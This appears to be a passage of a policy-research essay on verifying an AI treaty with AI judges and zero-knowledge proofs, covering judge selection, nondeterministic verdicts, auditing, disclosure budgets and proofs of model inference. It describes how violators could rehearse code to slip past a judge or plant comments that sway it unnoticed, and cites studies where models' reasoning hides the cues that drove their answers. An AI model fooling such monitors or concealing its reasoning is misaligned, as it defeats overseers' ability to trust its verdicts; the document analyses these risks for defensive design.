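Some evidence supports choosing the judge model by a draw. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, rewording the policy changed the models' verdicts in some cases, but any two models had fewer than 20% of these cases in common. Weaknesses of this kind seem specific to each model, so code that exploits one judge's sensitivity to wording would probably fail with another.

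The parties could draw the question at random too, but only from a list both had approved beforehand. The developer would not accept a question it had never seen, since the inspecting party could use such questions to extract a trade secret one bit at a time. Seeing the list in advance, however, would let the developer rehearse against all of it.

### An open or a hidden judge

Both sides want to examine the judge before they rely on it, which is easiest if each has a copy. Shumailov and colleagues point out that running the judge in a TEE more or less requires an open model, because the parties can't fully check software they aren't allowed to see. But they warn that an adversary with a copy can prepare deceptive inputs offline, so an open model may not be the best choice. The inspecting party would never learn about the failed attempts. A cheater can also practice in private against a Fiat–Shamir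 proof, but there the parties can make the soundness error so small that practice is useless.

If the model is secret, a developer would suspect a judge supplied by the inspecting party of having a built-in bias against it, and the inspecting party would suspect a judge supplied by the developer of favoring the developer. Outside researchers couldn't test the model for either of them. Secrecy may not even stop the developer from rehearsing on public models, because strong models share many errors, and code that gets past every public model has a better than average chance of getting past the hidden one.

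Researchers have studied a version of this dilemma called strategic classification, in which people change their behavior to get a better result from a rule, as loan applicants do with a credit score. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure how much worse the rule-maker does with an open rule than with a hidden one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the opposite quantity, a "price of opacity", and give a condition under which hiding the rule leads to more errors. People who don't know the rule still try to game it, but they respond to their guess at the rule, so the rule-maker can no longer predict what they will do.

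Whether secrecy helps a rule-maker depends on whom it faces. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a rule-maker does better by hiding its random choices from a pure adversary but revealing them to people who merely adapt to the rule in their own interest. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding the rule from such people can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case.

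A treaty has to deal with both compliant developers and violators. A compliant developer would run an open judge on its own code and rewrite whatever set off a false alarm, while a violator would use the judge to look for noncompliant code that passes. Openness therefore probably leads to fewer false alarms and more false passes.

The parties could compromise by sealing the judge and allowing each developer a few logged trial runs. The number of runs would have to be quite small. If each attempt by a violator has an independent 5% chance of passing, three runs give it a 14% chance of finding code that passes, and twenty give it a 64% chance.

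### Ten violators in a thousand inspections

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose an AI judge detects 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 2% of compliant cases. Inspectors use it in 1,000 inspections, 10 of which involve violators.

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 28.8 | 971.2 | 1,000 |

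Only 9 of the 28.8 alarms, or about 31%, are true, so an alarm from this judge justifies further investigation but not an accusation. A pass is more informative, since it lowers the probability that a developer is violating the treaty from 1% to about 0.1%.

A second judge could review the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm 8.1 true alarms and 0.4 false ones, so 95% of confirmed alarms would be true. But if it confirmed half of the first judge's false alarms, 9.9 would remain, and only 45% of confirmed alarms would be true.

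All of this assumes that violators don't prepare. If they rehearse and detection falls to 30%, the inspecting party learns very little from the inspection, because only 13% of alarms are true and a developer who passes still has a 0.7% probability of being a violator.

### Penalties and a fair chance of detection

Inspections can work without near-certain detection. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, tries to deter violations as well as detect them. Its safeguards glossary gives the example of a fresh fuel inspection with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods in which a violation could occur. If she can commit to a random schedule, the inspected party complies as long as she has inspections left.

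A simple calculation shows how much detection is enough. Suppose a violation is worth G to the developer if it goes undetected and costs it P if it is caught. With a detection probability of d, the violation doesn't pay if

d·P > (1 − d)·G, that is, if d > G / (G + P).

A detection probability above 10% is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is nine times the gain, but it has to be above 80% if the gain is four times the penalty. A state that expects automated AI research to give it a decisive lead might consider almost any penalty small by comparison.

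Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of its chance of being caught. A developer that has rehearsed with an exact copy of the judge may put this chance at nearly zero, so even a very large penalty would not deter it. Penalties are more useful when the judge is sealed or randomly drawn, because the judge then only has to keep the developer from being confident of passing. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the developer would have to be at least 90% sure of passing for the violation to be worthwhile. Preventing that much confidence is much easier than ruling out even a one-in-a-million chance of success.

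Nuclear inspectors also expect the other side to work against them. The IAEA uses the term "concealment methods" for anything a state does to lower the probability of detection, such as falsifying records or replacing missing fuel with dummies. But inspectors who count and measure a random sample of items can calculate their chance of picking a dummy. Inspectors who use an AI judge can randomize which model reads the code, but they can't calculate the chance that the model will recognize what it reads.

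Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If the parties imposed them based on an alarm alone, about two in three penalties in the example above would fall on compliant developers. The investigation that follows an alarm therefore needs a much lower error rate than the AI judge, and will probably require the developer to show people some evidence.

### Violations nobody specified

An AI judge can notice violations that the negotiators didn't think of, whereas a proof always passes whatever its predicate leaves out.

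For example, the negotiators of clause B may have thought only of code that trains a model on research tasks. The judge might find a program that records everything the developer's researchers type, along with their reasons for each experiment, to use as training data for a model that will later take over their work. No list of forbidden techniques would have included this, but a reader who understood the clause's purpose could see the problem.

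An AI judge can also help with Clause A. A judge that reads the logging code alongside the treaty could point out the confusion over units that lets a developer prove compliance while exceeding the limit.

The confidentiality audit proposed by Shumailov and colleagues relies on the judge to recognize unsafe ways of storing data, since its prompt doesn't list them. But a judge that can only answer whether clause B has been violated can't report a problem with clause A. The parties could allow a third answer, meaning that something else in the evidence needs attention. This would reveal slightly more about the evidence and probably cause more false alarms, because almost any large codebase contains something odd.

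The parties would also find it difficult to measure how well a judge detects violations that nobody specified in advance, because putting a violation on a list of test cases means specifying it. One team could write the question for the judge while a separate team, which hasn't discussed the rule with them, invents violations of the rule's purpose. The resulting detection rate would still be an average over the violations that one team thought of. But even a judge that noticed only one in five of these violations would detect some that a proof cannot.

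## Whether the same evidence gives the same verdict twice

Suppose an AI judge flags a repository, the developer asks for a second run, and the judge passes the same repository. The two sides then have to decide which verdict counts. People often say that a judge should be "reproducible", but they may mean that it repeats its output exactly or that its verdict stays the same when the wording changes. A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, though people tend to assume it is correct.

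A judge can have any one of these properties without the other two. Take a repository that violates clause B:

- Judge 1 writes exactly the same text every time it reads the repository. It passes the repository under the agreed wording and raises an alarm under a paraphrase. Its output is repeatable, but its verdict is unstable and wrong.
- Judge 2 reasons differently on every run and passes the repository however the parties phrase the question. Its verdict is stable but wrong.
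- Judge 3 also reasons differently on every run. It always raises an alarm under the agreed wording, which is correct, but passes the repository under a paraphrase.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model scores every possible next token, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, because of rounding.

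Computers store the scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, so the result is 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the sum in brackets is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

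Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds thousands of terms at a time, and the small rounding differences carry over from one layer to the next.

The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt sent twice can get different answers because other people's requests shared the batch. The order also depends on the hardware, since different generations of chips add numbers in groups of different sizes.

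For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Rounding changes the text only where two tokens have nearly equal scores, but one different token can change everything after it.

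The lab then replaced the parts of the software that add up numbers with batch-invariant kernels, which are routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the new routines. LMSYS has since built such kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, objects that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even those that nobody needs to repeat. The slowdown matters much less to two governments that want one careful reading of a repository than to a company with millions of users. The governments can also fix the batch size, because a sealed environment has no other users.

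They may not even need special kernels. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified software on NVIDIA chips and found that it repeated its results to the last bit as long as the conditions were the same. Someone who wants to repeat a run has to know five things:

1. the model of chip
2. the exact weights
3. how the operator divided the work among chips
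4. the software versions
5. the batch size at each step

The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

The checker doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one type of layer. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, though he expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

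### Accepting noise while catching a substitute

If the conditions don't match exactly, a checker has to distinguish rounding differences from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that relies on how most software chooses tokens at random. The software uses a seed to draw a random number for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers, so an honest run can differ only because of rounding.

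1. The two sides agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and the seed.
2. The operator runs the model and hands over the input and the output.
3. The checker feeds both into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the text again.
4. At each position, the checker adds the same random numbers to the scores and finds the token that its own copy would have picked. If the operator's token is the same, the position scores 0. Otherwise it scores the gap between the two totals, up to a cap.
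5. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs on different chips.

If the checker's copy gives "Queens" a total of 12.31 and "New" 12.30, an operator who reports "New" adds only 0.01 to the sum of the gaps, which rounding could easily explain. A different model would more often choose tokens whose totals in the checker's copy are well below the highest.

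In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered setup scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Stored intermediate values rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
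|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The checker needs about 1,000 tokens to catch the 4-bit version reliably while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. That version is a cheaper copy of the same model, so a different model should be easier to catch. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different kinds of chips. When the checker used the same setup as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

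The group also tested a variant in which the operator records a compressed sample of the model's internal values. This variant detects the 4-bit version from just two tokens, but it only shows that the model processed the text. A cheater could therefore write the text by hand and run the right model over it afterwards.

A yes-or-no verdict is a single token, far too short for the main method, so the checker would also need the judge's notes. Notes of thousands of tokens would be long enough, but the machine's operator could still cheat. If up to 2% of tokens can differ for innocent reasons, 10,000 tokens of notes may contain up to 200 differences. The operator could try different choices wherever two tokens are nearly tied, then submit a version of the notes that ends in a pass. Repeating the computation exactly would expose this, because only one version of the notes is correct.

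A failed check doesn't always mean cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the companies that differed most from the reference used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. The parties would have to agree on the template as well as the weights.

With both DiFR and exact repetition, the checker has to run the model on the same text, so it needs the weights and the input. The inspecting party can get the weights if the judge is an open model. But the input is the developer's repository, which the inspecting party isn't allowed to see, so it can't do the check itself.

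### How often verdicts flip

Two runs can differ in many words and still end in the same verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how often the verdict changes by having four AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

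Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed about 5% of the time, but the disagreements were concentrated in a few cases. On one set, the model gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The disagreements mostly averaged out when Ayyagari used the verdicts to rank models, but they can't in an inspection, which depends on a single verdict.

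Legal questions, which are closer to clause B, have the same problem. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew up 500 questions from real court cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. Each model sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even at temperature 0.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models on deliberately borderline judgments, such as whether a response was harmful. The table shows how often verdicts changed for the most and least stable models on each test.

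| Change to the prompt | Most stable model | Least stable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| 64 random characters added | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Two opposing arguments swapped | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The study avoided paraphrases because they can subtly change the meaning, especially when a judge applies a specific policy, so a verdict that flips after a paraphrase may be reasonable. Random characters carry no meaning, so a verdict that depends on them is arbitrary. Weng and colleagues' tests with reworded policies suggest that some flips after paraphrases are arbitrary too.

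### Votes and seeds

Lowering the temperature is the easiest way to make verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), going from temperature 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

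The parties could also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether a small model refused harmful requests. One run at temperature 1 matched the result of five runs 90.3% of the time, and three runs matched it 94.8%.

Voting works well when the judge gives the same verdict in a large majority of runs. If it raises an alarm in 80% of runs, a majority of five raises one 94% of the time. If it raises an alarm in 55% of runs, a majority of five does so only 59% of the time, and even a majority of 101 does so only 84% of the time. Close splits seem to be common among cases where the verdict varies between runs. Of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied in Ayyagari's test, only about a quarter had a single dissenting run, and half were split seven to three or closer.

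Voting also makes a consistent mistake more likely. A judge that wrongly passes a violation in 80% of runs will pass it 94% of the time when the verdict is the majority of five runs.

Another remedy is to fix the seed. Together with fixed software and hardware, this makes even a run at temperature 1 repeatable. But if the judge would raise an alarm with 55% of seeds, the chosen seed determines the verdict, and the verdict doesn't show that the case was close. Fixing the seed also doesn't remove contradictions that don't come from randomness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges contradicted themselves about the same pair of answers. On hard questions, one small model scored about 0.38 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

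A fixed seed also helps a developer who tests its code on a copy of the judge before the inspection. If the developer knows the seed, code that passes the test is certain to pass the inspection. Temperature 0 has the same weakness because the output doesn't depend on a seed. The parties can prevent this by waiting to choose the seed, as they do with the judge, until the developer has committed to its repository. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a hash of the two becomes the seed. Nobody can predict the run until the numbers are revealed, after which anyone with the weights and the repository can repeat it.

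### A valid proof stays valid

Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this problem, even though two proofs of the same claim usually look different. The prover uses fresh random padding each time, so a second proof that the training logs satisfy clause A would probably have no lines in common with the first. The inspecting party runs the verification program on each proof, and both pass, so it has no reason to compare them.

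Checking a proof is exactly repeatable because it uses whole numbers modulo p, and the order in which they are added doesn't change the result. Anyone who keeps a non-interactive proof can check it again years later on any computer and get the same answer. If the developer's software crashes while making a second proof, the first is still valid. The only way to cast doubt on it is to find a flaw in the proof system or the predicate.

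### Disputed verdicts between rivals

An unwelcome verdict is easier to dismiss when it comes from an AI judge. A developer that triggers an alarm can blame it on unlucky rounding, and an inspecting party that distrusts a pass can do the same. Cankaya warns that numerical noise gives rival states plausible deniability.

Allowing reruns makes inconsistent verdicts a bigger problem. Suppose the judge raises an alarm about a borderline repository in 60% of runs. A developer that can demand three more runs has a 78% chance of getting at least one pass. An inspecting party could also rerun the judge on compliant code until it raises a false alarm. If 2% of runs end in a false alarm, the party has about an even chance of getting one within 35 runs.

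Letting the losing side argue with the judge would be no better. In *Jagged Judges*, models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts in response to scripted objections, and more of these changes worsened the verdict than improved it.

The parties could instead agree that only one run counts and record all its conditions. If a rerun under the same conditions gives a different result, they know that somebody made a mistake or tampered with the run, because the difference can't be due to chance. A developer could still complain that another random seed would have produced a pass. Its agreement to the single run weakens that complaint, but the complaint is more serious when the developer is accused of breaking a treaty than when little is at stake. In close cases, the parties may therefore want people to review the evidence before anyone acts on the verdict.

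## Checking a verdict later while the evidence stays secret

Doubts about a verdict may arise years after the inspection. A new government might question a pass that its predecessor accepted, or a developer might contest an old alarm after the engineers who ran the judge have left. Auditability is the ability of someone who was not present to check how the parties reached a verdict. It involves three separate questions:

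- Did the parties follow the agreed procedure?
- Was the procedure a good one?
- Was this particular answer right?

An AI judge that passes every repository may follow the agreed procedure exactly, and it will usually be right if most developers comply, but the procedure is worthless because it can't detect violations.

### Following the agreed procedure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions that follow announced rules, applied in the same way to every case. They argue that an authority can demonstrate this without disclosing its rules or its data. It publishes commitments to its decision program, the data in a particular case, and the outcome, then proves in zero knowledge that running the committed program on the committed data gives the committed outcome. If the program commitment is the same in every case, the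 authority used one program throughout, and if it published that commitment before it knew the cases, it can't have tailored the program to anyone.

Their main example is the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 green cards a year. Some applicants suspect the government of favoring certain people, and programming errors led it to announce incorrect results initially for fiscal year 2012. Publishing the source code would not settle these doubts because the program takes its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw. Many applicants also want to keep their applications secret. With commitments and a recorded random seed, the State Department could prove that it ran the draw properly without revealing the names.

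Clause A fits this scheme well because the verification program is public, the developer has committed to the logs, and anyone who keeps the proof can recheck it without seeing the logs. For clause B, the scheme's A would be a commitment to the judge's weights, software and question, its B a commitment to the repository, and its C the verdict. To show that the verdict came from running that judge on that repository, the parties would need a TEE's signature, an exact rerun or a proof of the model's computation. Kroll and colleagues point out that such commitments only work if the system is fully reproducible, so the parties have to record everything that could affect the run.

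The article stresses that procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good. A developer could prove that it had applied a badly written predicate correctly every time.

### Judging the procedure and the answer

To assess the procedure for clause A, a reviewer has to assess the predicate, which is public. Few people can read a circuit with millions of gates. More can read the program that a zkVM runs, though they then have to trust the compiler. A reviewer who can't read either can still ask engineers to test the program on invented logs. If the predicate is correct and the logs are genuine, the answer is right except with a tiny probability, called the soundness error.

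The AI judge's question is much easier to read. A diplomat can understand clause B and may have helped to write it, but she can't tell from the wording how the model will treat a safety team's test suite. To find out, she needs the judge's results on the test repositories that both sides wrote. Those repositories contain no trade secrets, so the parties can keep them and let a later reviewer run the judge on them again.

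It is harder to find out whether the judge was right about one developer's code. An exact rerun can confirm that the record is genuine, but it will repeat any mistake. A different model, or a person both sides accept, has to examine the repository afresh.

Lawyers are used to this kind of review. Kroll and colleagues explain that legislators often leave rules vague on purpose, because they can't agree on the details or foresee every situation, and that courts settle the meaning in later disputes. They therefore advise computer scientists to build systems that people can review afterwards, rather than ones that merely comply with a specification. Clause B will probably cause such disputes however carefully the negotiators word it.

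### The judge's stated reasons

An AI judge could explain its decisions, as a human court does, but a useful explanation of an alarm would name the file and describe the training method in it. That may be the information the developer wants to protect. In Duddu and He's experiments, undefended models readily revealed secrets when their answers were unrestricted.

The explanation may also omit what drove the verdict. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* with 15 open models of 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees and included a cue about a person's preferences, such as being conservative. The cue came either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. It either stated the preference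 or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

For answers that followed the preference, the researchers then counted how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool, or when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

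A compliance judge reads raw files, which is closest to the condition in which the models' reasoning was least complete. A developer could plant a comment saying that a joint commission had already approved a program, and the comment might change the judge's verdict without appearing in its notes. However, the study was about pleasing a user, so the rates could be quite different for verdicts on code.

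Short public explanations are probably less reliable than private notes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, according to a keyword count. Reviewers would learn more from the notes, but the notes are also more likely to quote the developer's code.

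Research on AI judges has similar findings, although the models are older. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers, one labeled as from 1950 and the other as from 2025. On factual questions, the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points toward the supposedly newer answer, and none of its written reasons mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the date 57% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Some of the labels' influence may be avoidable. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference made judges' rankings and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels.

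A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the evidence and running the judge again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that investigates models this way. In one case, a random-number function had parameters named "max" and "min", and Gemma-3-27B misstated its range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently misled it.

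If a compliance judge attributes an alarm to the line connecting a test scorer to the training program, the reviewer can delete that line and see whether the alarm disappears. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a similar test for the reasoning itself. If replacing a step with its opposite doesn't change the answer, the step was irrelevant.

Such experiments currently seem more informative than looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI agent predict which edits would change the model's behavior. But experiments on a whole repository are expensive. Ten edits with 30 runs each would cost about $25,000 at the $85 per reading estimated earlier. The experiments also require the original evidence, and every result that leaves the sealed environment discloses a little more about it.

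### What the verdicts disclose

A series of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities, so twenty answers can single out one of 1,048,576. Suppose the inspecting party knows that a developer's training recipe is one of about a million combinations of settings. It could number the combinations in binary and ask for the recipe's number one digit at a time. A less obvious method is to ask whether any program uses a learning rate above a certain value, then adjust the value after each answer.

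On average, n yes-or-no answers can multiply the inspecting party's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^n. This limit holds only on average because a single lucky question can reveal everything. If the inspecting party asks whether the recipe is number 734,512 and the answer is yes, it learns the whole recipe, though this will happen only about once in a million tries.

A fixed compliance question usually discloses much less than one bit, since both sides expect a pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 inspections, about 97.1% ended in a pass. The average information in each verdict was therefore

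−0.971 × log₂(0.971) − 0.029 × log₂(0.029) ≈ 0.19 bits.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not protect against a badly chosen series of questions, because each proved statement reveals information. Suppose a training run used between 0 and 1,024 units of computation. The developer proves that the total is below 512, then that it is at least 256, then that it is below 384, and so on. Even though every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, the inspecting party knows the total to within one unit after ten proofs and to within a thousandth of a unit after twenty. The developer can refuse to prove a statement, but refusing would also suggest an answer.

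Both methods therefore need a question budget, which limits how many questions the inspecting party may ask and requires the developer to approve their content. The parties should count how much each answer could disclose, not just the number of questions. An auditor that can answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" discloses up to two bits per answer, so ten such answers can reveal as much as twenty yes-or-no answers. Appeals and questions repeated after the evidence has changed also count against the budget. If several states inspect the same developer, they need a shared budget, because five allies with 20 questions each could pool 100 answers.

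### Commit now, challenge later

A developer can keep appeals possible by committing to its records now and opening some of them later, inside a sealed environment. Because it doesn't know which records the inspecting party will choose, it has to keep all of them in order. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a whole inspection system around this idea, called commit-and-challenge. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system would work as follows:

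1. Simple devices called network taps hash the data that enters and leaves the developer's AI servers. Only the signed hashes leave the building. The developer recomputes them to make sure that the taps sent nothing else.
2. The developer stores the data, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of data contains.
3. At any later time, the inspecting party can choose a random sample of hashes. The developer then has to load the matching data into an isolated group of computers in its own facility.
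4. The group has at least three computers from different supply chains. The developer trusts one, the inspecting party another, and a third party the last. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, repeats the AI computation and checks whether it broke any rules, perhaps with the help of an AI inspector.
5. If the computers agree, both sides receive the result. When there is no violation, this can be as little as a list of the hashes that the computers checked.

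Cross-checking removes the need for a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks it's unrealistic to expect rival states to trust the same chip, and doesn't want to rely on TEEs for the same reason.

If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different output, or the three computers disagree, the parties have to investigate. A computer could also be rigged to cause a disagreement, and the missing result would leak one bit to its owner, so the design also includes a budget for faults. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could come from a technical error or cheating, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on how much more the developer must disclose at each stage of an investigation. The paper leaves the details open because they are partly political.

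The inspecting party can re-examine old records with newer software, which may be the most attractive feature for clause B. A developer may find forbidden code that gets past every judge available in 2026, but it can't test that code against a model that won't be released until 2029. The prospect of re-examination gives even a fairly weak judge some deterrent value, provided the evidence still exists and a violation discovered three years late still carries a penalty.

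Random samples are good at detecting widespread violations, as in the checks of training runs. In an appeal, the reviewer would instead ask for the specific repository in dispute, and the judge would have to read all of it.

Cankaya would replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical, so that no device belonging to the inspecting party handles the secret data. Based on published speeds for a model with 13 billion parameters, the paper estimates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 AI responses a day from a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If all the proofs passed, the inspecting party could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the fleet's responses were falsely reported. But proof systems work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem. Even with such a proof, somebody would have to judge whether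 the AI's use was allowed.

The system exists only as a draft, and the paper invites experts to find its mistakes. The isolated computers may be the hardest part to secure. Some of them belong to the inspecting party and handle the developer's most valuable data, so even a leak of a few bits could do harm.

### Keeping evidence and erasing memory

The developer wants the judge to forget the repository as soon as it has answered, while a reviewer wants a complete record. The developer can reduce this conflict by keeping the record itself. Since it already owns the repository, it only has to store an exact copy of the version the judge read.

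The parties don't need to store the judge's notes either, if they can repeat the run exactly. Before erasing its memory, the sealed environment could publish a commitment to the notes. A reviewer could later rerun the judge on the stored repository under the recorded conditions and use the commitment to confirm that the new notes match the old ones. The reviewer's questions would count against the same budget as before.

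The developer also needs to know that the environment erased everything. Cankaya describes one way to check this, which is to fill the whole memory with random data that the machine can't compress, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. If the machine returns every piece in time, it has no room left to store secrets. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers, and hours for their drives.

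A small secret is harder to rule out than a large one. A 40-megabyte repository takes one part in 25,000 of a terabyte of memory, so the developer would need to request about 75,000 pieces for a 95% chance of noticing the gap. That many requests may be feasible, but a stolen training recipe could fit into a few kilobytes, which would take far more requests to detect. Removing or destroying the drives may be simpler.

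A commitment doesn't force the developer to preserve anything. Kroll and colleagues note that someone can commit to meaningless data, or destroy the originals and leave the commitment impossible to open. The overseer then knows that something is wrong but not what. US courts may presume that evidence was unfavorable to a party that lost it to keep it from the other side. Baker and colleagues mention a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Without such a rule, a developer whose forbidden code passed in 2026 would have a strong reason to destroy the repository before a better judge could read it. Because fires and disk failures can destroy evidence too, the treaty should also require copies in more than one place.

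For clause A, the developer could make a proof at the end of each month and then delete the logs, because nobody needs them to recheck the proof. Deleting the logs protects the developer's secrets better than keeping them in a sealed archive. But if someone later discovers that the predicate counted operations in the wrong unit, the old proofs can't show whether the developer stayed within the intended limit, and the developer can't make new proofs without the logs.

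The parties therefore have to decide how long the developer must keep its evidence. A longer period gives future judges more time to discover a violation, but also gives thieves more time to steal the archive. Training methods lose much of their commercial value as the field advances, though, so a theft in the last few years of storage would probably do less damage than one in the first few.

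## Proving that the agreed model produced the verdict

A reviewer who reruns the AI judge has to load the developer's repository, and one who relies on a TEE's signature has to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof could remove both requirements. The developer would run the judge on its own computers and prove that the agreed model, reading the committed repository, gave the verdict it reported. For clause B, this would work as follows:

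1. Both sides choose an open model as the judge. Each computes a commitment to the weights and to every other constant in the computation, using its own copy.
2. They fix the question, the permitted answers and the exact format in which the model receives the question and the code.
3. The developer commits to its repository.
4. If the judge chooses tokens at random, the inspecting party now sends a random number that helps to set the seed.
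5. The developer runs the judge and proves that some repository matches the commitment and that this model, given the question and that repository, answers "no violation".
6. The inspecting party checks the proof against the commitments. It learns the verdict but sees neither the code nor the judge's notes.

The inspecting party has to compute the commitments in step 1 itself. Solberg warns that a prover who supplies the constants can choose them to its own advantage, for example by changing a table of function values that the model uses.

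### A model in whole numbers

A proof needs an exact function, but an ordinary language model's results can vary slightly because its rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Proof systems therefore use a version of the model that works in whole numbers.

Suppose a layer of Sable's model receives the numbers 300, −520 and 90, and the next step accepts only numbers from −127 to 127. Sable divides them by the smallest power of two that brings all three into range. Dividing by 4 would leave −130, so it divides by 8, which gives 37.5, −65 and 11.25, and rounds these to 38, −65 and 11. It corrects for the divisor after the next matrix multiplication. A sum of 32,768 products of two such numbers stays below 2^29, and Sable's modulus is about 2^31, so the sum can't wrap around. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so an integer judge produces the same text on every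 computer.

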